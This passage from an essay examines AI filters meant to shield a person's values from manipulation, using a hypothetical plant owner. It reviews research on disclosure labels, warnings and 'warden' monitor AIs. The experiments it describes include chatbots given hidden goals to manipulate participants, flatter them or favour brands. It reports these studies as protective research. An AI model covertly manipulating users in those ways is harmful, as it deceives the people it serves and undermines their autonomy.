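Dai's next worry is what happens when everyone has a filter that models senders. Suppose he changes his mind in a direction that Christiano's filter didn't predict and wants to discuss it. His own AI might warn him that the message would make him look more suspicious to Christiano's AI and more likely to be blocked, now or later, and ask whether he still wants to send it. Many people would drop the subject. Dai concludes that a society's moral progress would then depend more on what the filters predict and let through than on what people think.

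This could happen even if the filters never blocked a message. Suppose Mara watches the film, begins to doubt her trade and thinks of writing to other plant owners. Her assistant warns her that their filters will probably flag the letter as a sign that somebody has manipulated her, so she writes about refrigeration costs instead. Other owners with the same doubts get the same warning, and since nobody mentions having doubts, each owner concludes that nobody else has them. If developers then update the filters using the messages people do send, the filters will treat such doubts as even more unusual.

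Switching to Christiano's design wouldn't entirely remove the problem. A filter that judges messages by their effects wouldn't flag a person just for saying something out of character, but it might flag anyone whose messages keep pushing readers in the same direction, as reformers' messages do. By this measure, someone who spends ten years arguing that animals matter would look like an attacker manipulating readers gradually.

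Dai's second worry is that an early mistake could become impossible to correct. Suppose the filters wrongly treat concern for animals as a mark of manipulation, and an engineer notices the error. To get it fixed, she has to persuade other people that concern for animals can be sincere and reasonable, but their filters will flag her message because it expresses that concern. The recipients can't tell whether she wants to improve the filters with them or is attacking them, because an attacker would gain the most from changing the filters and would send the same proposal. Her reasons might never reach anyone able to act on them, even if they are excellent.

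### Where Dai and Christiano disagree

Christiano and Dai disagreed partly about timing. Christiano was thinking of people who need protection while they go about their ordinary business, and Dai of people trying to work out together what is right while some of them sabotage the attempt. Christiano hoped to put off most of this moral work until the period of rapid technological change ends. Until then, a person could tell her AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, and to rely on carefully chosen material for any new moral progress. He worried that people wouldn't wait, but would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them from the results. He was less worried about whether communities could learn to trust one another again afterwards.

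Postponement is a problem for Mara, who has to decide this year whether to go on slaughtering cattle. If her assistant discounts untrusted material until the dangerous period ends, it will probably discount the employee's letter, and her values will stay as they are until then. Somebody must also choose the trusted material. Christiano accepts that a protected society may not develop the way it wants to, and may have to decide for itself which changes count as undesirable drift. He regards this as largely separate from the problem of building AI systems that do what their users intend.

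Regaining trust after a long separation may be harder than Christiano expects. One reader of his work feared that small groups who trust one another would keep deliberating well but be unable to pass on what they learned, because outsiders would suspect manipulation. Christiano has suggested that people who have been apart could share detailed records of their history, or join new communities whose members have pasts that others can check. He calls these measures exotic, and the first would require people to give up a great deal of privacy before anyone would listen to them.

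Christiano and Dai also differ over how well people recover from bad ideas. In the comments on Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition*, Dai asked why Christiano seemed so sure that almost everyone would eventually abandon the bad ideas they had been talked into, and what would make them do so. Dai thinks new technology can damage a society's habits of reasoning without anyone intending it, and gives cable news and social media as examples. He doubts that many people will shield their thinking from further disruption, and he thinks those who do might never recover what they had already lost. Christiano's postponement is much safer if people tend to recover, because those who come out of the dangerous period with mistaken values can still correct them.

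The most important difference is whether an AI can judge moral arguments for itself. If Mara's AI can assess them as well as any attacker can, it can deliver the employee's letter because the reasoning is good, or point out where the reasoning fails. It then hardly needs to know who wrote the letter or how many drafts there were. Christiano expects a defender to be roughly as good at this as the attacker. Dai thinks nobody understands moral reasoning well enough to build such a defender, or to recognise one. The attacker doesn't need that understanding, because he only has to predict what will persuade Mara. A defender that predicts this equally well may still be unable to tell her whether the argument is sound.

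## Choosing what to do with a suspect influence

Suppose 1,000 messages bearing on Mara's values reach her assistant in a year, 20 of them are corrupting, and the assistant flags 90% of the corrupting messages and 10% of the legitimate ones. It then flags 18 corrupting messages and 98 legitimate ones, so if it blocks everything it flags, about 84% of what it blocks is legitimate. Any filter that looks for something rare faces this problem. If 200 of the messages were corrupting, the same filter would flag 180 corrupting messages and 80 legitimate ones, and most of its blocks would be correct. With only 20 corrupting messages, 18 of them caught, the filter would have to flag fewer than 18 of the 980 legitimate messages, or under 2%, for most of its blocks to be correct.

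Mara would probably be pleased with this filter. Of the 884 messages that get through, 882 are legitimate, and she can't learn about the 98 legitimate messages it blocked unless the assistant releases some blocked messages at random as a check.

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged message is corrupting, *H* the harm that blocking a corrupting message prevents, and *C* the loss from blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does more good than harm on average if

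*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Here *p* is 18/116, so *H* must exceed about 5.4 times *C*. That may hold for a scheme to get Mara's plant cheaply, but probably not for a slanted newsletter. Trainers still have to make a value judgement to use the inequality. A trainer who thinks arguments about animals are worthless will set *C* near zero and block them on slight suspicion.

Milder responses lower *C*, but they usually prevent less of *H* too:

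| Response | If the message is corrupting | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | It never reaches Mara | She loses the message without knowing it |
| Delay it | It arrives later, perhaps too late for the sender's plan | It may arrive too late for her to act on |
| Label the sender's aim | She reads it on her guard | An honest sender loses some of her trust |
| Supply the opposing case | She reads it beside a reply | The assistant may argue her out of a sound conclusion |
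| Question her | She has to explain her change of mind | She may come to doubt a change that was sound |
| Let it through but postpone irreversible decisions | It may persuade her, but she can still back out | She goes on longer with something she now thinks is wrong |

### Telling the reader what the sender wants

Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Without a label, the chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent AI label did not reduce the shift, which was 13.1 points, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine.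 A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

A label on the rancher's letters should therefore reveal that a rival firm wants Mara to sell, since telling her only that an AI wrote them might do little. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so the disclosure may have weakened good arguments along with bad ones. Part of the effect may also have come from revealing that the chatbot was told to hide its purpose, an instruction an honest sender would not have given. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all parts of the disclosure together, so they can't separate their effects.

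Even a vague warning can have a large effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. Warnings cut the change in political attitudes by 48.1%. Also telling participants which way the AI would argue made no detectable difference. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did not make people distrust everything a machine produces. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also weakens beneficial persuasion, such as a conversation that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. If it does, it could help preserve false beliefs.

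In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 participants made decisions with an AI's help, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations the AI was honest, and in the other half it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but couldn't block anything. The warden cut the rate at which manipulative AIs achieved their hidden goals from 65.4% to 30.4%, but it also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest AI.

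At Mara's rate of 20 manipulative messages in 1,000, a warden with these effects would prevent about seven manipulated decisions and spoil about 84 good ones. This is a rough projection from a small experiment, and not all of the 84 would be real losses. In one task, people refused an honest assistant access to a folder but offered to send it the files it needed. Mara might also learn to ignore warnings that were usually wrong. Still, a warden that only gives advice can do a lot of damage when manipulation is rare.

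Some of the warden's mistakes also favoured particular values. When an honest investment adviser recommended the fund with the best expected return, the warden sometimes treated this as possible manipulation and reinforced participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome, even though their stated goal was to maximise returns. A warden for moral arguments could similarly mistake an unfamiliar way of weighing considerations for manipulation.

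The timing of a warning seems to matter. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with an AI that used tactics such as flattering them or favouring certain brands. People without protection followed its slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings shown during the manipulation lowered this to 53.7%, while briefing people beforehand made no significant difference. Yet 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and the warnings did not significantly increase awareness. People may resist manipulation without being able to identify it, so a trainer can't judge a label by asking users what they noticed.

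A label may also be hard to take back. In the experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one group saw the AI's manipulative tactics during the chat, and the other learned of its true incentive only afterwards. The group that had seen the tactics still rated the AI's advice lower after both groups knew the truth. That AI deserved the distrust, but if a mistaken label has a similar effect, Mara will keep reading her employee's letters with suspicion after the assistant withdraws its warning.

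### Whether the doubt spreads to what is true

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people were more likely to mistake true news for false than false news for true. A warning that makes everything seem less credible therefore adds to the more common error.

Some warnings have made people doubt true claims as well as false ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong they had no significant effect, and in the United States the effects had disappeared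 a week later. The effects might persist if a filter issued warnings every day. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that a single brief tip helped people detect fake images without making them doubt real ones, and contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which repeated training made people judge more images to be fake.

Results are more encouraging for inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques before they meet them. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. An earlier reanalysis of games alone had found that they made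 people more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people which techniques commonly appear in false claims, such as appeals to fear or borrowed authority, and which tend to appear together. They also reminded people that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. In an experiment with 749 Americans, belief in true claims averaged 5.08 or 5.09 on a seven-point scale in every group, trained or not. The training widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by a statistically significant 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics, but the average increase of 0.23 points was not significant. More people dropped out of the training than the other conditions, so those who finished it may have been unusually motivated.

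The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older language model. When Guo and colleagues gave it the list of techniques without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it got better at telling true claims from false ones. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, improved even without the reminder. Training a filter to spot persuasive techniques may therefore make it underrate true claims, because people use the same techniques to defend them.

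*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the added scepticism may be an artefact of test design, such as including too many false items. People who keep seeing false claims have good reason to become suspicious. Guo and colleagues showed each participant 13 false claims and 7 true ones, whereas only 2% of Mara's messages are corrupting. Training that works well in such a test could still make her too suspicious of her ordinary messages.

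All these experiments on misinformation also depend on knowing which claims are true. Researchers can measure whether training makes people doubt real slaughterhouse footage, but they have no comparable way to check the employee's argument that a livelihood doesn't justify an animal's pain. If a warning makes that argument half as persuasive, researchers can't tell from the experiment whether the warning prevented an error or caused one.

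Supplying the opposing case gives Mara more to think about than a warning does. But the title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) indicates that a correction can work without making the person better at judging the next claim, so Mara might come to depend on her assistant's replies. The assistant may also debate far better than the employee, so its skill alone could persuade Mara to reject a sound letter. If it answers only letters that criticise the meat trade, it becomes an advocate for the trade. Answering letters on both sides would reduce that bias but make Mara's post much longer.

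### Limiting how far and how fast values may move

A system could avoid judging individual messages by limiting how much a person's values change overall. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. Let *θₜ* be the person's preferences at time *t*, *π* the system's policy, and *π₀* a baseline policy for comparison. The divergence at time *t* is the distance *d* between the preferences she can be expected to have under each policy:

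*Δ(t)* = *d*(E[*θₜ* | *π*], E[*θₜ* | *π₀*]).

The constraint caps this divergence at every step and gives the whole period, from 0 to *T*, a budget *B*:

*Δ(t)* ≤ *δ*max for every *t*, and

*Δ(0)* + *Δ(1)* + … + *Δ(T)* ≤ *B*.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap for each step to limit the speed of change, but they define *Δ(t)* as the person's distance from the baseline. She could therefore cross the whole permitted distance in a single step. To limit speed, the cap would have to restrict how much her preferences move between one step and the next.

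Suppose the assistant measures Mara's concern for animals on a scale from 0 to 100 over twelve weeks, with a cap of 10 and a budget of 60. The baseline is what her concern would have been without the message or letters in question, and to keep the example simple, each source acts alone:

| Influence | Effect on her concern | Largest divergence | Total divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancher's letters | Rises by 0.75 each week | 9 | 58.5 | Passes |
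| Employee's letter | Rises by 8 in the first week and stays there | 8 | 96 | Exceeds the budget |
| Film | Rises by 15 in the first week and stays there | 15 | 180 | Exceeds the cap and the budget |

The manipulator moves Mara further than the employee does but stays within both limits because he moves her slowly. A sudden conversion, like Saul's on the road to Damascus, would not be allowed, whatever its cause. The budget also penalises changes that last, since each week away from the baseline uses up more of it. With a budget of 60, even a one-point change would exceed the limit after 60 weeks. To allow moral growth that lasts a lifetime, the trainer would have to raise the budget, which would also give a patient manipulator more room.

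The constraint also misses shifts that cancel out on average. If a chatbot tosses a coin to decide whether to move a person 20 points one way or the other, her expected position doesn't change, so *Δ(t)* is zero. The constraint would allow this, even though the chatbot always moves her a long way. Averaging the size of the shifts, regardless of direction, would fix the problem.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course reflects addiction, discrimination or violence. For Mara, the baseline could be a year in which she sees only the clean inspection record, or a year in which she regularly walks the floor of her own plant. The film causes a large divergence from the first baseline but perhaps almost none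 from the second, in which case blocking it would move her away from the baseline. Choosing between them requires deciding what a plant owner would normally know about her plant, and people who disagree about the meat trade are likely to disagree about that.

Kanwal and Tran add a constraint on beliefs that better distinguishes the film from the rancher's letters. It rules out systems that are expected to increase the factual errors that affect a person's preferences. The letters give Mara a false belief about who is writing to her, while the film corrects a false belief about her plant. The constraint applies only to factual errors, so it doesn't help with the employee's moral argument.

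### An adviser that asks questions

The assistant could instead deliver a suspect message and talk with Mara about what it changes. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) describes a personal adviser that reasons with its user in this way. It keeps one model of the person as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and tries to help her close the gap. When she disowns a value, the adviser considers whether it misunderstood her from the start, whether she has really changed, or whether she still holds the value and is making excuses for not living up to it.

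The adviser would fail if it always held her to her old values or accepted every new one immediately. Lang has it ask what she used to believe, what she felt when the conflict arose and why the old value no longer seems right. A sudden, major change with little explanation needs more support than a small one. The adviser can't veto her decision, but it can decline to update its model of her until she has given reasons. She has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves, so the adviser doesn't have to decide whether cattle matter.

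Questions can also show a person that she hasn't changed. Mara says she wants to treat animals humanely, and the film shows that her plant doesn't. Lang's adviser looks for conflicts between a person's values and her behaviour, so it would have reason to raise the film with Mara. A filter that questioned her only when she changed her mind would make it easier for her to carry on as before.

Lang tests the idea against Mark Twain's character Huck Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. The adviser supports a person's considered values by default and treats the feeling of having betrayed them as evidence of weakness. Huck holds the values of a slave-owning society and feels guilty for breaking them, so the adviser would tend to side with his conscience against his sympathy for Jim. Lang accepts that such evidence can be overruled and that a feeling the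 person doesn't yet endorse may be the beginning of a better value. But an adviser that knew only Huck's stated values and his guilt would have little reason to treat him as an exception, and it might need its own view about slavery to do so.

The adviser may also change people by describing them. Lang worries that users will defer to a machine that seems to know them better than they know themselves, and that a false description may become true as a result. He recommends that the adviser influence people as little as possible by default, and expects many advisers to send their users out to meet other people. A user who aspires to complete self-reliance might still become isolated. Lang would blame her aspiration, not the adviser, but her isolation would still be a problem for a filter meant to prevent freezing.

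There is little evidence yet that questioning works. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who had to write a response to each warning followed slanted recommendations 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly less often than people with no protection. This doesn't refute Lang, because typing a reply while planning a trip involves much less than a conversation about one's values. But Lang also requires the adviser to be competent in every area of philosophy, and Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows how to build or recognise such a machine.

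### Keeping mistakes correctable

If the assistant can't tell whether a change is sound, it can at least help Mara avoid acting on it in ways she can't undo. It could deliver the rancher's letters and ask her to wait before signing a sale. A short pause might achieve little, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a chatbot's effect on political attitudes sometimes lasts for weeks, and the moral judgements that Teng and colleagues studied had not moved back after two weeks. A longer pause would give Mara time to find out who the rancher is.

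Waiting has drawbacks even when it leaves her options open. The buyer may withdraw, and if the employee is right about animals, each week of delay adds to the harm she is trying to stop. Selling a plant is hard to reverse, but so is slaughtering a cow. An assistant that postpones only the sale treats continued slaughter as the default and gives the animals' deaths no weight.

Paul Christiano favours restricting binding commitments about one's own future decisions, and admits that this is paternalistic. AI could let people commit themselves in ways that no later change of mind could undo, for instance by having an incorruptible machine enforce a set of values for ever. Christiano thinks totalitarian government, which people often discuss as a source of such permanence, is a small part of the risk, since free people could also choose to lock in mistaken views.

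A ban on permanent commitments is paternalistic if it overrides, for the person's own good, a choice that she makes freely and that affects only her. One defence of the ban draws on Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. Mill held that we respect a person's choices for the sake of her freedom, so that reason can't justify letting her give her freedom up. Lang uses a similar argument to rule out an adviser that becomes its user's dictator. The argument is strongest against total submission, and much weaker against permanently blocking one kind of message, which leaves the person free in everything else.

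Many commitments affect other people. The pastor in Buck Shlegeris's scenario wants to protect his congregation's faith, and the children growing up in it haven't agreed to be bound. Stopping him from permanently binding them protects them from his choice, so it isn't paternalism towards him. A similar argument might apply to Mara's future self, who must live with a commitment she may no longer want. But if future selves counted as other people, the state could forbid almost any risky choice on their behalf, including smoking and unwise marriages.

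Christiano's restriction makes early mistakes easier to correct, but it also removes a defence that could protect sound values from manipulation. Mara may want a filter she can't switch off because she expects a skilled manipulator to persuade her to switch it off. If the law guarantees that she can always undo her commitment, the manipulator knows he can always try to make her undo it.

A time limit would be a compromise. Mara could lock her filter's settings for a year, after which they would lapse unless she renewed them. Before deciding, she could review a sample of what the filter had blocked. She could still correct a mistake, and a manipulator couldn't talk her out of her protection in one bad week. But a year is arbitrary, and the rancher's AI could time its most persuasive letters for the week of the renewal.

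## Whose view of moral progress the filter applies

Suppose the trainer of Mara's assistant is honest, supports no campaign, and doesn't want his filter to push anyone towards his own opinions. His moral views would still affect what reaches her, because people with different moral views would make different decisions when building a filter.

### How an honest trainer's views get in

To teach the filter to recognize manipulation, the trainer needs a definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes four features that a definition could use: an incentive for the AI to change people, an intention to change them, covertness, and harm. The rancher's letters have all four. But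 suppose the rival firm signs its letters, admits its aim and has an AI choose each letter from a dozen drafts. A trainer who looks for covertness will probably accept those letters, while one who looks for incentives will call them manipulative, because the AI succeeds whenever Mara moves. A trainer who looks for harm will label the film from her plant according to whether he thinks she would be worse off without the business.

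He then hires people to label examples. Suppose 60% of the people in his recruiting pool consider an emotional sermon about animals manipulative. If he asks five of them at random, the majority will call it manipulative about 68% of the time. If he asks 25, that rises to 85%. He may mistake this added consistency for accuracy, but the extra raters only make the labels reflect that pool's majority opinion more reliably. Another pool, in which 40% held that view, would give the opposite label just as consistently.

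He will probably also tell the filter which sources to trust. The official inspection record for Mara's plant is clean, and someone shot the film in secret. A filter that gives more weight to inspectors than to activists may classify the film as a likely fake. This is often a sensible way to judge facts, but inspectors record what the existing rules cover, so a person with a new kind of moral complaint rarely has an official record to support it.

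Some conclusions will strike the trainer as so odd that he suspects any argument for them. Suppose that 90% of true moral conclusions have an apparently flawless argument in their favour, and that 10% of false ones do too. A trainer who gives the employee's conclusion about animals a 50% chance of being true, and then finds no flaw in his letter, should raise that to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

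A trainer who starts at 2% should end at only about 16%, and will think it likely that the letter contains a trick he hasn't spotted. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting points.

Anthropic builds a similar suspicion into its own model, Claude. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, the company tells Claude to distrust its own moral reasoning when the conclusion seriously conflicts with basic values most people share, however convincing each step seems. That is a reasonable precaution for a powerful system that people will try to argue into doing harm. But a filter that applied the same precaution to Mara's post would disadvantage a reformer whose conclusion most people still find outrageous.

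The trainer can't avoid these problems by inferring Mara's values from her behavior alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is. Let *R(x)* be how much Mara wants option *x*. If she always picks the option with the highest *R*, she behaves exactly like someone whose wants are −*R* and who always picks what she wants least. The second description is implausible, but it fits the same data, and only an assumption about human rationality excludes it.

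More plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. Mara would keep the plant open and skip articles about slaughter whether she cared nothing for cattle or cared but avoided thinking about them. To choose between these explanations, the trainer has to decide what counts as a lapse of reason in a plant owner.

### What would count as progress

If the trainer can't avoid having a standard, he could at least look for a defensible one. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), focus on the widening of moral concern to people of other races, to women and to some animals. They also count better moral reasoning and ceasing to condemn harmless conduct as progress. They explain the widening of concern partly in evolutionary terms. People tend to extend concern to outsiders when life is secure and to withdraw it when they see signs of disease, scarcity or hostile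 groups.

A filter that favours wider moral concern would deliver the film and the employee's letter. If it tested only the direction of a change, it would also deliver the rancher's letters, though Buchanan and Powell could object that deceiving Mara does not improve her reasoning. The filter's trainer would also have to decide which extensions of concern are correct. Opponents of abortion want to extend moral standing to embryos, and a film from an abortion clinic has much in common with a film from a slaughterhouse. A trainer who admits one and blocks the other relies on his own view of who deserves concern.

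Buchanan and Powell's theory also suggests that filtering could make Mara care less about outsiders. They argue that people care less about outsiders when they feel threatened, and an assistant that keeps telling Mara that strangers are trying to exploit her makes her surroundings feel threatening. This is an extrapolation, since they were writing about whole societies, but it gives a trainer who wants users to care more about outsiders a reason to use warnings sparingly.

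In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher proposes a procedure for identifying moral problems. He thinks of progress as getting away from problems rather than approaching a goal, much as doctors can make progress against disease without a picture of perfect health. A person's complaint about how others treat her identifies a genuine moral problem if the participants in an ideal conversation would uphold it. That conversation would include everyone affected, use the best available information, and aim at an outcome they could all live with. Kitcher's examples include slavery and the treatment of women, where the powerful long ignored the people with the most to complain about, some of whom had learned not to complain.

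On this account, the filter should bring Mara complaints she doesn't normally hear. It would deliver the film and the employee's letter, and look for workers who would lose their jobs if the plant closed. It would block the rancher's letters, because they misinform her and the rancher isn't interested in an outcome she could accept. But cattle can't join a conversation. If someone speaks for them, the participants have already conceded much of the employee's case, and if nobody does, they have rejected it without a hearing. Kitcher's procedure therefore works best when people already agree on who is affected.

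Wei Dai doubts that most moral change comes from anything like reasoning. He thinks many AI researchers picture people as unsure about morality and eager to think it through, which may be true of moral philosophers and a few others. He thinks the writer Will Storr is closer to the truth in describing morality as a game in which people gain standing by displaying the virtues their group rewards. The rules vary from place to place and change over time, but players experience them as facts. Storr quotes Arthur Koestler's account of becoming a communist in 1931, when everything seemed to fall into place at once. Koestler would have felt the same way whether he had found the truth or a new group to impress.

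Some of the evidence for this picture is weak. Storr mentions a study of 11,672 American organ donations, of which only 31 were anonymous. But many living donors give to a relative, who would almost certainly know who the donor is. Wanting status also doesn't make a person's conclusion wrong. In the late 1780s, fashionable British women wore Josiah Wedgwood's anti-slavery medallion in bracelets and hairpins. Some of them presumably wanted to be admired for it, but they were still right to oppose slavery.

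One commenter told Dai that nearly everybody's morality works this way, including that of philosophers, whose group rewards different things. Dai agreed, and worried about what will happen when everyone has an AI adviser to help them compete for moral standing. The same commenter thought people's real values are mostly inborn and fixed, and that the status game only determines which values they profess. If that were right, a filter would have little to protect except behaviour, but the commenter gave no evidence for this claim in the exchange.

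A trainer who shared Dai's worry might have the filter deliver facts and reasons but leave out who approves of them. Mara would get the employee's letter but wouldn't learn that a celebrity had endorsed it or that half her neighbours now look down on butchers. This would make fashionable nonsense less persuasive, but it would also have reduced the medallion's influence. The trainer is also playing a status game, and some of the conclusions he finds too odd to take seriously may be ones that would lose him friends.

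### What OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen

Letting the developer set the standard has practical advantages. The developer can test a rule across millions of conversations, correct it quickly and take the blame when it fails. People can also criticise the rules if the developer publishes them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet it accepts that even a phrase like "helpful and safe" rests on value judgements, which greater intelligence can't settle.

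One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it is for an assistant to stay neutral on moral questions. When a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first insists on discussing the ethics of the business. By the same reasoning, Mara's assistant should help her run a slaughterhouse without raising the ethics of killing cattle. Many people would say this respects her freedom, but someone who thinks her trade is an atrocity would say the assistant had taken a side. It is difficult to design a reply that both would call neutral.

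OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

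*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that deal almost directly with idealised deliberation. The model may consider how a user would respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and it may raise these with her. For example, if she is about to send an angry email, it can help her reflect. But it must not treat a prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism or worse. An assistant following this rule could tell Mara why a calmer version of herself might want to read the employee's letter, but it couldn't act as though she had already released herself from her promise to her father.

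Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character and judgement than on rules of action. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling her how it is influencing her, or if it expects that she would be upset to find out. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views. On contested moral and political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but it should not present a false balance where the evidence is clear.

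These rules mainly concern how a model itself influences people, whereas a filter has to judge influence by others. The disclosure test works well for both. The rancher's author couldn't tell Mara what he was doing, but the employee could. The firm that signs its letters would pass only if it were willing to tell her about the dozen drafts.

Balance carries over less well, because someone must decide which questions are contested. Educated people in slave-owning societies disagreed about slavery, so an assistant that gave both sides equal respect would have treated it as an open question. Most people today would want it treated as settled. A rule of balance therefore depends on which opinions the trainer considers reasonable, and that changes as morality does.

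Neither company can foresee every case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases. He also objects that OpenAI dropped guidance to love humanity and be curious when it removed "style" rules, because he considers neither a matter of style. Whether or not he is right, OpenAI judged which traits are moral and which are stylistic, quite possibly without any wish to steer anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company also admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so users can't learn from the published rules alone what a model will do.

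The main danger of letting trainers set the standard is that their decisions affect so many people. Readers can find an argument elsewhere if a newspaper editor misjudges it, but if a few companies' filters all wrongly exclude it, most people may never see it, including those who could have shown the companies their mistake. Outside advice helps only a little. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Spec, but the company gives final approval. OpenAI had about 1,000 people review proposed rules for an earlier version, and acknowledged that these reviewers didn't yet represent a broad range of views.

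### Rules a person sets for her own changes

Mara could write the standard herself. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference she might record. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, as when someone with racist reactions wants to be rid of them. A preference-change preference is about how her preferences come about. For example, Mara is willing to change her mind about cattle, but she doesn't want a competitor to trick her into it.

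Franklin and colleagues want researchers to study such meta-preferences and don't propose making them binding, but a designer could turn them into instructions for a filter. These would let Mara protect herself without anyone deciding whether slaughter is wrong. Franklin and colleagues also regard the usual conditions for idealised deliberation, such as calm and plenty of time, as meta-preferences, so she could replace those with her own. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. A woman who trusts sermons more than essays could have her filter let sermons through.

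She would still need help with the details, and that help would bring in other people's values. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people have strong reason to prefer methods of change that aren't manipulative, are used with their best interests in mind, and help them towards their own goals. The last condition comes from a school of thought that approves of guiding people as long as the guidance doesn't change their goals. A filter that enforced it would block any influence that gave Mara a new goal, such as caring about cattle for their own sake. The "best interests" condition is hard to apply because the employee and the rival firm could each claim to have hers in mind.

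The greatest danger is that the rules keep the person who wrote them from changing their mind. Suppose Mara bans shocking footage because she once saw a fake. The ban will also block honest footage. If her rules allow calm essays, an essay might persuade her that such footage can be honest, and she could lift the ban. But if she also bans messages that argue for loosening her rules, because she fears manipulators, she will block the essay that could have helped her discover her mistake.

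It is also unclear how much authority the rules should have. Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Mara mildly prefers not to change her mind through grief, and then badly wants to sell after a death at the plant, somebody has to weigh the two preferences. If the assistant does it, the result again depends on the trainer's judgement.

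### A legal minimum

Public rules could forbid the worst methods and leave the rest to individuals. Leiser (2024) examines one such rule, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as a response to designs that exploit psychological weaknesses and lead people into decisions they didn't intend. The draft that Franklin and colleagues discuss covered subliminal techniques that distort behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The final version adds deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, and bans them when they impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

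The best argument for a legal minimum is that citizens can contest it in courts and elections, which they can't do with a company's training data. A legal minimum also protects people who never chose a filter. The rancher's letters would probably break Article 5 if they led Mara to sell at a ruinous price, because the letters deceive her and the loss is large.

If the letters changed only what she cared about, the case would be much harder to make, because a court can value a meat-packing plant but would struggle to decide whether a woman who has stopped caring about her father's firm has been harmed. Article 5 also doesn't cover a filter's wrongful blocks. A developer worried about liability would have a reason to block more, and no matching reason to deliver a film that a customer never learns about.

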